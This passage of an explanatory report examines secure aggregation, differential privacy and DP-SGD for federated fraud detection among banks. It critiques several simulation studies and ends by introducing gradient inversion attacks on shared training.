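The server adds 92, 34 and 87 to get 213, which wraps around to 13, the sum of 4, 7 and 2. Each number it received was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so no single number reveals a bank's update. For a weighted average, each bank sends its record count and its weight multiplied by that count. In the earlier example, the server would learn the totals 400,000 and 120,000, and divide the second by the first to get 0.3.

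This simple version fails if a bank's connection drops, because its partners' masks no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues solved this by having each participant split the secret behind its masks into shares and distribute them, so that a large enough group can rebuild the secret for the server. But a server could then falsely claim that a bank had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask its update. To prevent this, each participant also adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of it. For any participant, the others will reveal shares for the original masks or the private one, never both. This protects the updates if more than half of the participants finish the protocol. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read some participants' memory.

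The protocol made each participant send 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection when 1,024 participants each contributed about a million numbers. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the main drawback of the full version is that every participant has to pair with every other, and a later version reduced the overhead by pairing each one with only a few. The number of pairs matters for thousands of phones, but a consortium of 12 banks has only 66. The banks could instead encrypt their updates homomorphically, so that the server adds them up without decrypting them. Karatas and colleagues warn that if all the participants share one key, anyone who has the key and intercepts another bank's update can read it.

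Secure aggregation hides which bank contributed what, but the sum can still reveal information. In the clinic example, the server would learn that a customer of at least one bank had paid there. If there are only two banks, and Bank A receives the shared weight of 0.3 and knows both record counts, it can subtract its own contribution and work out that Bank B's weight was 0.6. The banks also receive the finished model, and masking during training does not limit what someone can extract from it.

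### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses that last problem. It applies to a procedure M that takes a dataset, uses some randomness, and releases a result, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. Take any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

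Including one person's record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would be without the record, plus a small allowance δ, where e is about 2.718. The same limit applies to removing the record, so including it can't make a result much less likely either. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, no record has any influence, and a model trained that way would learn nothing from the data.

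The allowance δ should be well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST draft by Near and Darais (2023), describes a procedure that picks one person out of *n* and publishes their data without any noise. This procedure satisfies the definition of differential privacy if δ is greater than 1/*n*. Two banks with 400,000 records between them should therefore insist on a δ well below 1/400,000, or 0.0000025. The usual way of training private models adds noise that does not fail so abruptly, but no one can tell from ε and δ alone which kind of procedure was used. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final edition of the guidelines.

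The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever else an attacker knows and however the released result is processed afterwards. Older methods of anonymising data can fail when an attacker has outside information. In 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used sex, postcode and date of birth from voter registers to find the Massachusetts governor in a medical database from which the names had been removed.

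Differential privacy does not prevent two harms that customers may care about. First, if a model learns that applications sent from a certain type of phone at night are often fraudulent, the bank may reject an honest person who applies that way. Differential privacy offers no protection here because the model can learn this pattern without that person's record. Second, the guarantee covers only what the owner of the data deliberately releases. Near and Darais write that a breach of the raw data will "completely nullify" it. Even if IDScan.net had trained its models with perfect differential privacy, the stolen licence scans would have been just as useful to the thieves.

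### Turning ε into odds

The number ε is hard to interpret on its own, but it translates directly into how much an attacker can learn. The privacy blog Ted is writing things describes the standard scenario, in which the attacker knows the whole database except whether their target is in it. The attacker starts with some suspicion that the target is there and then sees the released result. If δ is 0, the definition implies that

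odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds before

An attacker who is 50 percent sure that a person's data was included has odds of 1 to 1. At ε = 1, differential privacy limits those odds to 2.72 to 1, or 73 percent. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,026 to 1, or 99.995 percent.

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
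| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These percentages are ceilings for an ideally informed attacker, and a real one will usually learn less. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) proves more precise limits that depend on ε, δ and the attacker's chance of succeeding before seeing the release. A moderate ε helps more against harder attacks. Suppose the guarantee covers any change to the contents of a record, and an attacker wants to guess six unknown digits of someone's document number. The attacker has a one-in-a-million chance before the release and at most about a 2.2 percent chance after it, even at ε = 10. But the same ε gives almost no protection against an attacker trying to tell whether the person was in the data.

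Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments show that the higher values do not always provide meaningful privacy. How to choose ε is still an open question. If a company advertises differential privacy without stating its ε, readers can't tell how much protection it provides.

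### Training with clipped and noisy steps

Adding noise to a neural network's weights after normal training would ruin the model, because nobody has a good way to calculate how much one record can affect the weights, and a company would have to add enough noise to cover the worst case. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, added noise during training instead. (This is Martín Abadi, not Aydin Abadi, who worked on Starlit.) Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes each training step as follows.

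1. **Sample.** The software picks a random batch, in which each record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient *g* for each record and shortens any whose length exceeds a limit C, by dividing *g* by max(1, ‖g‖ / C). A gradient five times too long shrinks to a fifth of its length, and one within the limit stays as it is.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a normal distribution to every weight's total. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is a number the company chooses.
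4. **Step.** It divides by the batch size and moves the weights as in ordinary training.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, which makes it possible to calculate how much noise will hide that change. With batches of 500 and σ = 4, a single record can change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, while the noise added for each weight has a standard deviation of 4C. The batch as a whole can still affect the model because gradients that roughly agree add up across records and training steps, while the noise partly cancels over many steps. In a model with a million weights, the combined noise has a length of about 4,000C, compared with at most 500C for the sum of the batch's gradients. This is one reason to expect private training to be harder for a large face-recognition network than for a small fraud model.

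Training takes thousands of steps, and each step weakens the privacy guarantee. Under basic composition, the values of ε add up, so ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1. Near and Darais call the total a privacy budget. If simple addition were the only way to bound the total, no one could train a neural network with a useful guarantee.

Random sampling reduces privacy loss because a record that isn't in the batch can't influence that step. If each record has a 1 percent chance of being picked, the privacy loss from a step falls to very roughly 1 percent of what it would be without sampling. Abadi and colleagues also devised the moments accountant, a more careful way of adding up the losses across steps, which tracks how the privacy loss is distributed rather than only its upper limit. With this method, ε grows with the square root of the number of steps,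 so taking four times as many steps only doubles ε.

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" (2016) gives an example with 10,000 training steps, batches of 1 percent of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The older accounting method gives ε ≈ 9.34, and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. If δ is ignored, an attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that a person's record was in the training data could become 99.99 percent sure under the first figure and 78 percent sure under the second. The training run and its noise are the same in both cases, and the moments accountant only proves a tighter limit on the privacy loss. Two companies can therefore report very different values of ε for identical protection, and a buyer needs to know the accounting method before comparing them.

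DP-SGD is also difficult to tune. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that its performance is highly sensitive to the clipping limit, the amount of noise, the learning rate and the batch size, and that it can amplify existing biases. Clipping probably contributes to the bias, because unusual records tend to produce the longest gradients, which clipping shortens the most. In a bank's data, the unusual records include frauds and customers from small minorities. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy in simulations of fraud detection.

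In federated learning, the banks also have to decide who adds the noise. If the server does it, the banks must trust the server with their exact updates, or at least their exact sum. If each bank adds enough noise to protect its customers on its own, nobody needs to trust the server, but the total contains much more noise than the shared model needs. With secure aggregation, each bank can add only part of the required noise. To reach a standard deviation of 4C in the total, each of ten banks can add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.26C, because the variances of independent noise add up. The masks hide the lightly protected individual updates, and the server sees only a sum that contains all the noise. If a bank drops out, its noise is missing from the total, so the others need to add a little extra.

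### One transaction or one customer

Differential privacy protects one record, so how much it protects a customer depends on what counts as a record. NIST defines *event-level privacy* in its glossary as protection for a single event, such as one transaction. User-level privacy protects everything one person contributed.

If a bank protects each transaction in a training set at ε = 1, a customer with 20 transactions is guaranteed only ε = 20. Removing one transaction can change the likelihood of a result by a factor of up to e, so removing all 20 can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. An attacker who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the customer's data was in the set could in theory become certain of it to within a few parts in a billion. To guarantee the customer ε = 1, the bank would have to protect each transaction at ε = 0.05, which would add about 20 times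 as much noise to a simple statistic such as a count.

Protecting single transactions hides whether a customer made one particular payment, but not a habit such as paying a clinic every month, because it shows up in many records. Near and Darais give a similar example with taxi data, where protecting each trip still exposes a passenger's usual destinations. They recommend user-level protection as the default and consider the unit of protection in many ways more important than the value of ε.

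A bank can get user-level protection by capping each customer's contribution. If it keeps only five of a customer's 20 transactions, it has to hide the effect of five records instead of 20, but it discards the other 15. Identity checks have a milder version of the same problem, because an applicant who failed the liveness test twice before passing may have three videos in the training set. A guarantee for one video protects that applicant less than it appears to. Someone who applies to two banks, each of which protects its applicants at ε = 1, has a weaker combined guarantee of ε = 2.

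### A noisy suspicion flag

A data holder that doesn't trust anyone else with exact data can add the noise itself before sending anything, which is called local differential privacy. The simplest method is randomised response, which comes from surveys on sensitive questions. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives an example in which participants answer randomly some of the time, so no single answer proves anything. Answering randomly more often increases privacy but makes the survey less accurate.

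Starlit applies randomised response to the banks' suspicion flags. A bank reports the true value of a flag with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite value otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the true value 73.1 percent of the time.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts and has flagged 1 percent of them. Of the 1,000 real flags, about 731 remain. Of the 99,000 unflagged accounts, about 26,600 are falsely flagged. The recipient sees about 27,350 flags, of which only 2.7 percent are real. This matches the table of odds, where an attacker who starts at 1 percent can reach at most 2.7 percent at ε = 1.

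No other choice of probabilities can improve on this figure. Suppose the bank gives false flags to only 10 percent of the unflagged accounts. It can then keep a real flag at most 27.2 percent of the time, which leaves 272 real flags among 9,900 false ones, so again 2.7 percent are real. The guarantee limits how much a flag can reveal about a single account, and that limit applies to a fraud model as much as to an attacker. At ε = 10, the value the Starlit researchers chose, fewer than five of the 99,000 unflagged accounts would get a false flag. A reported flag would then be real 99.6 percent of the time, which makes it useful to the fraud model but gives the account holder very little protection.

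The noisy flags are much better for estimating totals than for judging individual accounts. The recipient knows how often the bank reverses a flag, so it can correct for the reversals and estimate that about 1,000 accounts were originally flagged, with a typical error of around 300. With a million accounts, it would estimate 10,000, with a typical error of about 960. Adding accounts reduces the relative error in the total but doesn't make individual flags more reliable.

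### Why the match itself falls outside the guarantee

Differential privacy can protect the data used to train a face-matching model, but it can't usefully protect the match itself.

1. **A useful match depends heavily on one person's data.** Under NIST's rules, the software must accept a person compared with their own document at least 99 times in 100, and a stranger at most once in 10,000.
2. **Differential privacy forbids heavy dependence on one person's data.** If it protects the enrolled customer, replacing their template with a stranger's can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.
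3. **Matching needs a larger factor than a small ε allows.** Replacing the template has to reduce the probability of acceptance from 0.99 to 0.0001, a factor of 9,900. That requires an ε of at least 9.2.

At ε = 9.2, an attacker who is 50 percent sure of a guess can become 99.99 percent sure, and every further check on the same customer uses up more of the privacy budget. A smaller ε makes the check useless. At ε = 1, software that wrongly rejected 1 percent of genuine customers would accept at least 97.3 percent of impostors. Allowing a larger δ doesn't help, because at ε = 1 it would have to be about 0.99 for the check to work, which amounts to no guarantee. The same reasoning applies to a one-to-many search that reports whether a particular person is in the gallery.

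Differential privacy suits results that don't need to depend much on any one person, such as a model trained on a million faces, a matching threshold or a fraud rate that several banks compute together. If Entrust used an applicant's selfie to train a model with DP-SGD, the guarantee would limit what anyone could learn about that selfie from the model. It would not apply when Entrust compared the selfie with the applicant's passport. To protect that comparison, Entrust would need something like the encrypted matching in IDFace.

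The best objection to the third step of the argument is that it is too pessimistic, because a company could add noise to each template before storing it. This is local differential privacy applied to faces. Random errors in a template's 512 numbers partly cancel when software compares two templates, so matching might still work, while a thief would get only a noisy copy of the template.

The objection fails because further processing can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee. If a noisy template protected the customer's whole face at ε = 1, any match computed from it would have the same protection, and the same 97 percent of impostors would get through. Spreading the noise over 512 numbers doesn't change this, because the limit of 9.2 follows from the error rates alone. A system that matches well with noisy templates must therefore have a large ε for the whole face, or a guarantee that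 covers less than the whole face. For instance, a vendor might quote ε = 0.1 for each number in the template, which adds up to as much as 51.2 for all 512. Another vendor might guarantee only that nobody can distinguish two very similar templates, which hides small details of a face but not the person's identity.

Noise can still be useful without a meaningful ε. It might stop an attacker from training a good generator on stolen templates, or make it harder to extract someone's age or sex from them. How well this works can't be derived from the definition of differential privacy, but researchers have tested it on face templates.

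## Simulations of fraud detection shared between banks

A bank deciding whether to join a federated model needs to know how much more fraud it would catch than it does alone, and how much of that gain it would lose by adding noise for differential privacy. Researchers have tried to measure both with payment data, but apart from a few competitions and trials with banks, they have done it by simulation. In a simulation, one team generates artificial payments or divides up a public dataset, treats each part as one bank's data, and trains all the models itself. The results depend heavily on how the team divides the payments.

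### Five simulated banks

Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, tested federated averaging on five simulated banks. The researchers work for the chip maker NVIDIA, the banks J.P. Morgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada, and the technology company DeepTempo. Each simulated bank had 200,000 synthetic payments, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones, and between 0.50 and 0.60 percent of them were fraudulent. A program created four types of fraud:

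- **Location:** the phone mast used for the payment is far from where the customer should be.
- **New account:** a large payment leaves an account that is only minutes or hours old.
- **Dormant account:** a payment leaves an account that nobody has used for three to six months.
- **Unusual activity:** an account has far more transactions than is normal for its type.

No bank had all four types of fraud in its training data. The researchers trained the same small neural network in three ways and measured the average F1 score across banks and fraud types after 20 rounds. It was 0.643 when each bank trained alone, 0.903 with federated averaging, and 0.925 when they pooled all the payments. Federated averaging therefore achieved about 92 percent of the improvement that pooling brought over training alone. The scores settled within three to five rounds. Two variants of federated averaging designed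 for participants with very different data scored 0.903 and 0.905, almost the same as the standard version.

Much of the gain over training alone came from the design of the experiment, which tested banks on types of fraud missing from their own data. A bank can't easily learn to recognise those types alone. A bank that scored 0.92 on the types it had seen and zero on the others would average 0.69 if it had never seen one of the four types, and 0.46 if it had never seen two. The measured 0.643 falls between these averages. Roth and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement to fraud types that were new to a bank. Some banks that had trained mainly on location fraud reached F1 scores above 0.94 on new-account fraud after federated training. A large bank that has already seen most types of fraud would probably gain much less.

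The synthetic frauds were also easy to describe. In the generator, a normal account is at least 12 weeks old when it makes a payment, and an account used for new-account fraud is less than six hours old. A rule that flags payments from accounts less than a day old would catch every case of this fraud, and the five banks could have shared that rule without sharing any customer's data. Real fraudsters would respond by waiting longer before they used the account.

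The generator relabelled some fraudulent payments as honest to imitate the mistakes in real records. A model that correctly flags one of these payments is scored as raising a false alarm, which probably explains part of the gap between the pooled model's 0.925 and a perfect score.

NVIDIA develops FLARE, the software that coordinated the training, and sells the processors used for the training. It also provided the cloud service for the experiment, and seven of the 21 authors work there. However, the team published its code, including the payment generator, so independent researchers can check the results.

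### Ten banks from one card dataset

Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, used a public set of 284,807 real card transactions by European cardholders in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17 percent) were fraudulent. They divided the transactions among ten simulated banks by payment amount, so that each bank had a different fraud rate. The shared model caught 91.2 percent of the frauds in the test, compared with an average of 68 percent for the banks' own models.

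These percentages are based on very few frauds. Panth and Nigam set aside 20 percent of the transactions for testing, which leaves about 394 frauds for training, or 39 per bank. The shared model caught about 89 of the roughly 98 frauds in the test set, and the average local model caught about 67, a difference of about 22. A real bank with only 39 known frauds would be tiny, and most banks would have a much stronger model of their own to compare with the shared one.

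Panth and Nigam also estimated that the shared model flagged $120,450 worth of fraud that the local models would have approved. If that came from the 22 extra frauds, they averaged about $5,500 each, which is a lot for card payments. The researchers treat the figure as a relative indicator, not a financial forecast.

Precision is not reported, so the recall figures can't show whether the shared model is better or simply raises more alarms. The test set has about 56,900 honest payments. At a recall of 91.2 percent, 61 percent of the model's alarms would be right if it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of those payments, but only 14 percent would be right if it wrongly flagged 1 percent.

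The study's main contribution is Dynamic Sharded Federated Learning (DSFL), a new kind of secure aggregation that divides the banks into small groups in each round. Only banks in the same group exchange masks. Panth and Nigam report that DSFL takes 12.4 seconds to combine updates from 1,000 participants, compared with 85.2 seconds for Google's original method, in which every pair of participants exchanges masks, and 420.5 seconds for a method based on homomorphic encryption. But they ran it with only ten participants, all simulated on one machine, and extrapolated the rest with formulas that leave out network delays.

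A consortium of ten banks has so few pairs of banks that it hardly needs this speed, and smaller groups weaken the protection. In the experiment's groups of five, four banks that colluded with the server could uncover the fifth bank's update. Panth and Nigam recommend groups of 20, where 19 banks would have to collude, but ten banks can't form a group that large. The method also checks that updates haven't been garbled or altered, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't detect a well-formed update designed to harm the model.

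### How a useless model can score 99.8 percent

Deshmukh, Esteva de la Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in IoT-Enabled Digital Infrastructure*, trained a model on credit-card payments with Flower, another software framework for federated learning. The original abstract described the approach as highly effective and ready for real-world use. In a *Correction* (July 2026), they revised the abstract to describe the results as "simulation-based" and call for further validation in deployed systems. They also clarified that the algorithms were not new and that the simulation had ten participants with uneven data.

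The corrected abstract still leads with accuracy, reporting 99.95 percent for federated averaging on the card data. The data appear to be the same public set that Panth and Nigam used, or one with nearly the same fraud rate. In one run, an algorithm started with an accuracy of 0.18 percent, about what a model would score by calling every payment fraudulent. A model that never raised an alarm would score 99.83 percent on the set with 492 frauds, only 0.17 percentage points below a perfect model.

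One early result shows how misleading accuracy can be. After a single round without Flower, federated averaging had 99.82 percent accuracy, 56.17 percent precision, 50.69 percent recall and an F1 score of 51.20 percent. These figures are consistent if the last three are averages of the scores for honest and fraudulent payments. In that case, since the model got nearly all the honest payments right, it caught only about 1.4 percent of the frauds. Its accuracy was slightly lower than if it had labeled every payment honest. In later rounds the averaged recall rose above 90 percent, which would mean catching more than 80 percent of the frauds.

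The same problem arises in the NVIDIA study, where the fraud rate is about 0.5 percent and a model that never raises an alarm would be about 99.5 percent accurate. A fraud detection model is better judged by how far its accuracy exceeds that baseline, and by its precision and recall on the fraudulent payments alone.

Deshmukh and colleagues mainly compare training with and without Flower, which coordinates the training but doesn't add any fraud data. A bank can learn little from this comparison about the value of sharing. If the same algorithm scores better with Flower, some other detail of the setup has probably changed. A comparison between the shared model and one the bank trained alone would be more useful.

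### What differential privacy cost

Roth and colleagues also tested differential privacy in their five-bank experiment, in separate runs of 100 rounds each. Each bank added the noise itself by training with DP-SGD on its own payments, so the guarantee held even against a server that tried to infer private data from what the banks sent it.

The last column of the table shows what each F1 score would mean for a bank with 1,000 frauds. It assumes that precision and recall are equal, which means the number of missed frauds equals the number of false alarms.

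| ε for the whole training run | Average F1 | Frauds missed out of 1,000, if precision equals recall |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.920 | 80 |
| 50 | 0.889 | 111 |
| 10 | 0.879 | 121 |
| 1 | 0.791 | 209 |

Roth and colleagues describe the loss at ε = 10 as moderate and the guarantee as strong. The loss is fairly small, but at ε = 10 an attacker could in theory still become almost certain that a payment was in the training data. At ε = 1, which gives much stronger protection, the bank misses more than two and a half times as many frauds as it would without noise.

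The guarantee also protects single payments rather than whole customers, so someone with many payments in the data gets much weaker protection. Protecting whole customers at ε = 1 would take much more noise, and the study didn't test it. The paper's example code sets δ to 0.00001, but δ should be well below 0.000005, which is one divided by a bank's 200,000 payments.

Even at ε = 1, the shared model's F1 score of 0.791 is higher than the 0.643 of banks that trained alone for 20 rounds without noise, which a bank can leave out when the model is for its own use. But this advantage depends on the banks that trained alone not having seen every fraud type. A bank that had seen all four types might score close to 0.9 alone, and joining a federation at ε = 1 would then make its fraud detection worse.

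Private models scored lower on real card data. *IVA-FL* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven federated methods on card payments with a fraud rate of 0.17 percent. The researchers name a competition dataset from the engineering society IEEE-CIS as the source, but the fraud rate matches that of the 2013 European data. Federated averaging with DP-SGD caught 71 percent of the frauds at ε = 8, 68 percent at ε = 4 and 61 percent at ε = 2. The comparison includes no run without noise, so the results don't show how much of the shortfall the noise caused. When the researchers kept ε at 4 and reduced the share of fraud from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the share of frauds caught fell steeply for all six standard methods. When they made the split between banks very uneven, the share caught by federated averaging dropped to about 45 percent.

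### Why clipping and noise hurt rare classes most

Suppose a bank with 199,000 honest payments and 1,000 fraudulent ones wants to publish the average amount of each kind. One payment can change the fraud average by 199 times as much as the honest average, because the fraud average covers far fewer payments. The bank therefore has to add 199 times as much noise to the fraud average to protect each payment equally well.

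Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, proved that a similar problem affects a simple classifier that places the boundary between two classes halfway between their averages. If *r* is the number of honest payments per fraud, the error from the privacy noise grows in proportion to *r*, while the ordinary error from having few examples grows only with the square root of *r*. At a fraud rate of 0.5 percent, *r* is 199.

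In a neural network, clipping adds to the problem. Imagine a training step on a batch of 1,000 payments, including five frauds. The model already recognises the 995 honest payments fairly well, so each of them has a short gradient, say 0.1 times the clipping limit C. It gets the frauds badly wrong, so each of them has a long one, say 20C. If the gradients in each class point the same way, the two classes pull about equally hard:

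- **Honest payments:** 995 × 0.1C = 99.5C
- **Frauds:** 5 × 20C = 100C

This is how an ordinary network learns about rare cases. Clipping shortens each fraud's gradient to C, so the frauds' gradients now add up to 5C, compared with 99.5C for the honest payments. DP-SGD then adds noise, which at a noise setting of σ = 4 has a standard deviation of 4C in any one direction. That is nearly as large as the frauds' total but only about a twenty-fifth of the honest payments' total. Training for many steps can average out the noise, but each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

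Raising the clipping limit doesn't make the frauds easier for the model to learn. If the bank raises it to 20C, no gradient is clipped and the frauds' combined gradient is 100C again, but the noise grows to 80C because it is proportional to the limit. The ratio of fraud signal to noise stays at 1.25, and the signal from honest payments is now nearly lost in the noise as well.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, proved a limit on this damage for a small image-recognition network. The part of the error due to privacy is at most proportional to

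1 / (Λ × γ × F)

where Λ measures how much of a class's gradient survives clipping, γ is the class's share of the training data, and F is the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the noise. With the other factors equal, a class that makes up 0.5 percent of the data has a limit 199 times as high as one that makes up 99.5 percent. This is the worst case under simplifying assumptions, and the actual error can be much smaller. They also found that unusual examples within a class suffer more than typical ones. In fraud detection, those would be the new tricks that a bank most wants to learn about from other banks.

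Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy gap between groups under private training can be avoided. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that privately trained models stayed accurate for large groups, but their accuracy collapsed for underrepresented ones. According to the review in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), one study found that the gap comes mainly from changes in the gradients' direction, not their length, and another found that it can disappear if the developer tunes the settings for private training. But tuning requires many trial runs on the same records, and each run uses some of the privacy budget unless the developer has suitable public data. For this reason, Rosenblatt and colleagues left their private models at the default settings, which may partly explain their poor results for private neural networks.

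### Attempts to strengthen the fraud signal

Developers without privacy constraints often deal with rare fraud by copying the fraudulent records until they are as common as the honest ones. To balance 1,000 frauds against 199,000 honest payments, each fraud has to appear 199 times. Rosenblatt and colleagues showed that this copying weakens a differential privacy guarantee by the same factor, so a training run that should give ε = 1 gives only ε = 199.

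A popular alternative called SMOTE creates artificial fraud records by mixing pairs of similar real ones. One real record can influence many artificial ones, which weakens the privacy guarantee here too. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculated that with 10,000 records, 25 fields and one artificial fraud for each real one, training at ε = 1 would actually give ε = 213.

Giving frauds more weight in training doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because clipping comes afterwards. But clipping also means the extra weight achieves little if the frauds' gradients are already at the clipping limit, which Wu and colleagues call the "Clipping Bound Paradox". Giving honest payments less weight would rebalance the classes, but the noise would be just as large relative to the frauds' signal. Roth and colleagues used a training method that emphasises difficult cases, and their F1 score at ε = 1 still fell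 to 0.791.

Wu and colleagues designed a method to get around the problem by giving payments that the model gets badly wrong a higher clipping limit and less noise. At ε = 4, it caught 87 percent of the frauds, compared with 68 percent for federated averaging. However, the published algorithm doesn't seem to support the stated values of ε. It clips each gradient, uses the result to pick a nearby set of weights, computes a second gradient there, and adds noise to that one without clipping it. The guarantee of DP-SGD depends on clipping the gradient that receives the noise. The clipping limits and noise levels also depend on the private records, which the standard calculation of ε doesn't allow. Even if a proof could fix this, the method would still give fraudulent payments more influence over the model than other payments, and those records may belong to the victims.

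The most promising approach Rosenblatt and colleagues tested was creating synthetic data with differential privacy. The developer adds noise once, while measuring the statistical patterns in the real records, and then generates artificial records from the noisy patterns. The developer can generate as many artificial frauds as needed and train an ordinary model on the synthetic data, because further processing can't weaken the privacy guarantee. This approach ranked first among four private methods on seven of eight performance measures, on average across eight public datasets and values of ε from 0.05 to 5. A neural network trained with DP-SGD and extra weight for the rare class ranked last on most measures.

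The eight datasets had between 336 and 11,183 records and at most 32 fields, and none came from a bank. The method still took over 50 hours of computing, and the researchers warn that it becomes impractical as the number of fields grows. The synthetic payments in the NVIDIA study had more than 60 fields.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Data | Split | Comparison | Main result | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
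| Roth and colleagues | 1 million synthetic payments, 0.55% fraud | Five equal banks, none with every fraud type | Training alone; pooled data | F1: 0.643 alone, 0.903 shared, 0.925 pooled | None; 50, 10 and 1 per payment in separate runs |
| Panth and Nigam | 284,807 real card payments, 0.17% fraud | Ten banks, divided by amount | Training alone | Recall: 68% alone, 91.2% shared | None |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Card payments, probably the same set | Ten banks, uneven | The same algorithms without Flower | Accuracy: 99.95% | None |
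| Wu and colleagues | Card payments, 0.17% fraud | 10 to 200 banks, uneven | Other private methods | F1 for federated averaging: 0.658, 0.713, 0.745 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Rosenblatt and colleagues | Eight small public datasets | None, not federated | Other private methods | Private synthetic data ranked first on 7 of 8 measures | 0.05 to 5 |

Federated averaging had an F1 score of 0.879 at ε = 10 in the first study and 0.745 at ε = 8 in the fourth. The difference in ε is too small to explain that gap. The synthetic frauds follow simple rules, and each simulated bank had about a thousand of them, while the 2013 card data contains 492 frauds in total.

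Three of the federated studies seem to rely on that one card dataset, so they aren't independent confirmations, and its payments are 13 years old. Studies with other real financial records are rarer and also have weaknesses. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni, 2025) describes an experiment on mortgage defaults that divided loan records from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, among 14 simulated lenders. The shared model reached an F1 score of 98.2 percent, compared with 92.7 percent for local models, and also scored higher than the model trained on pooled data. Kennedy and colleagues treat this result as an "optimistic upper bound", partly because the loans date from the mortgage crisis of 2006 to 2009.

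### What would carry over to a real bank

The small gap between federated and pooled training is probably the most transferable result, because it depends less on which fraud types the researchers gave each bank than the gain over training alone does. A plausible explanation for the small gap is that averaging the banks' models works well when they all train the same small network on the same fields. But the five banks in the NVIDIA study were all honest and had equal amounts of data. Roth and colleagues expect greater differences between real banks, and recommend more complex averaging methods when fraud types or data volumes vary a lot.

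The gain over each bank training alone is much less certain. In the NVIDIA study, the local model was the same small network as the shared one, trained on fewer types of fraud. A real bank already has a fraud system, usually with rules its analysts have written, and none of these studies measured how much a shared model adds to such a system.

Differential privacy could weaken fraud detection less at a real bank than in the simulations. At a fixed ε, the noise needed to protect an average shrinks as the number of records behind it grows. A bank averaging over 10,000 known frauds would need a tenth as much noise as one averaging over 1,000. Secure aggregation could also reduce the total noise, since each bank would have to add only part of it, but Roth and colleagues left it for later work. Protecting whole customers instead of single payments would require more noise, perhaps enough to outweigh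 the benefit of the larger dataset.

Real fraud is also messier than either kind of test data. Fraudsters change their methods once a bank starts catching them, and a bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent, or never. An average F1 score of 0.903 means that at least 82 percent of the alarms were right, whereas Kennedy and colleagues cite estimates that more than 98 percent of money-laundering alerts are false. Laundering is a different problem and harder to detect, partly because the evidence lies in links between banks, and *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) examines when sharing that information is worth the loss of privacy. Still, a fraud team used to reviewing mostly false alarms should be sceptical of a simulation in which most alarms are right.

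Federated learning doesn't reduce what each bank collects, either. To detect location fraud, the model in the NVIDIA study compares the customer's location with that of the phone mast used for the payment. A bank that adopted the model would have to gather this data for every payment, including the 99.5 percent that are honest, and keep some of it for training.

Roth and colleagues suggest testing the shared model on real transactions in "shadow mode", where it runs alongside a bank's existing system without blocking any payments. The bank could then set both systems to raise the same number of alarms a day and count how many frauds each one catches. This comparison would avoid the problems with accuracy, missing precision figures and weak local models. The bank could also repeat the test at several values of ε before deciding how much privacy protection it can add without missing too many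 frauds.

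## Experiments that try to extract data from shared training

Researchers have attacked shared training to find out how much it reveals about the participants' records. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), these attacks first reconstructed single records from updates, and have since expanded to reconstructing large batches and exploiting leaks that build up over several rounds. How much an attacker can recover depends mainly on how many records go into each update, what kind of model the participants train, and whether the attacker only reads the updates or also tampers with the training.

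### Searching for the records behind an update

Gradient inversion means working backwards from an update to the records that produced it. The attacker is usually the server, which knows the current model and receives each bank's gradient. It generally can't run the calculation in reverse, but it can run it forwards on records it has made up. If x is the bank's real batch of records and x′ is the made-up one, the server computes

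1 − s(g(x′), g(x))

where g gives the gradient and s is the cosine similarity that face matching also uses. The result is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. The server keeps adjusting the made-up records to bring the result closer to zero, and they often end up resembling the real ones.

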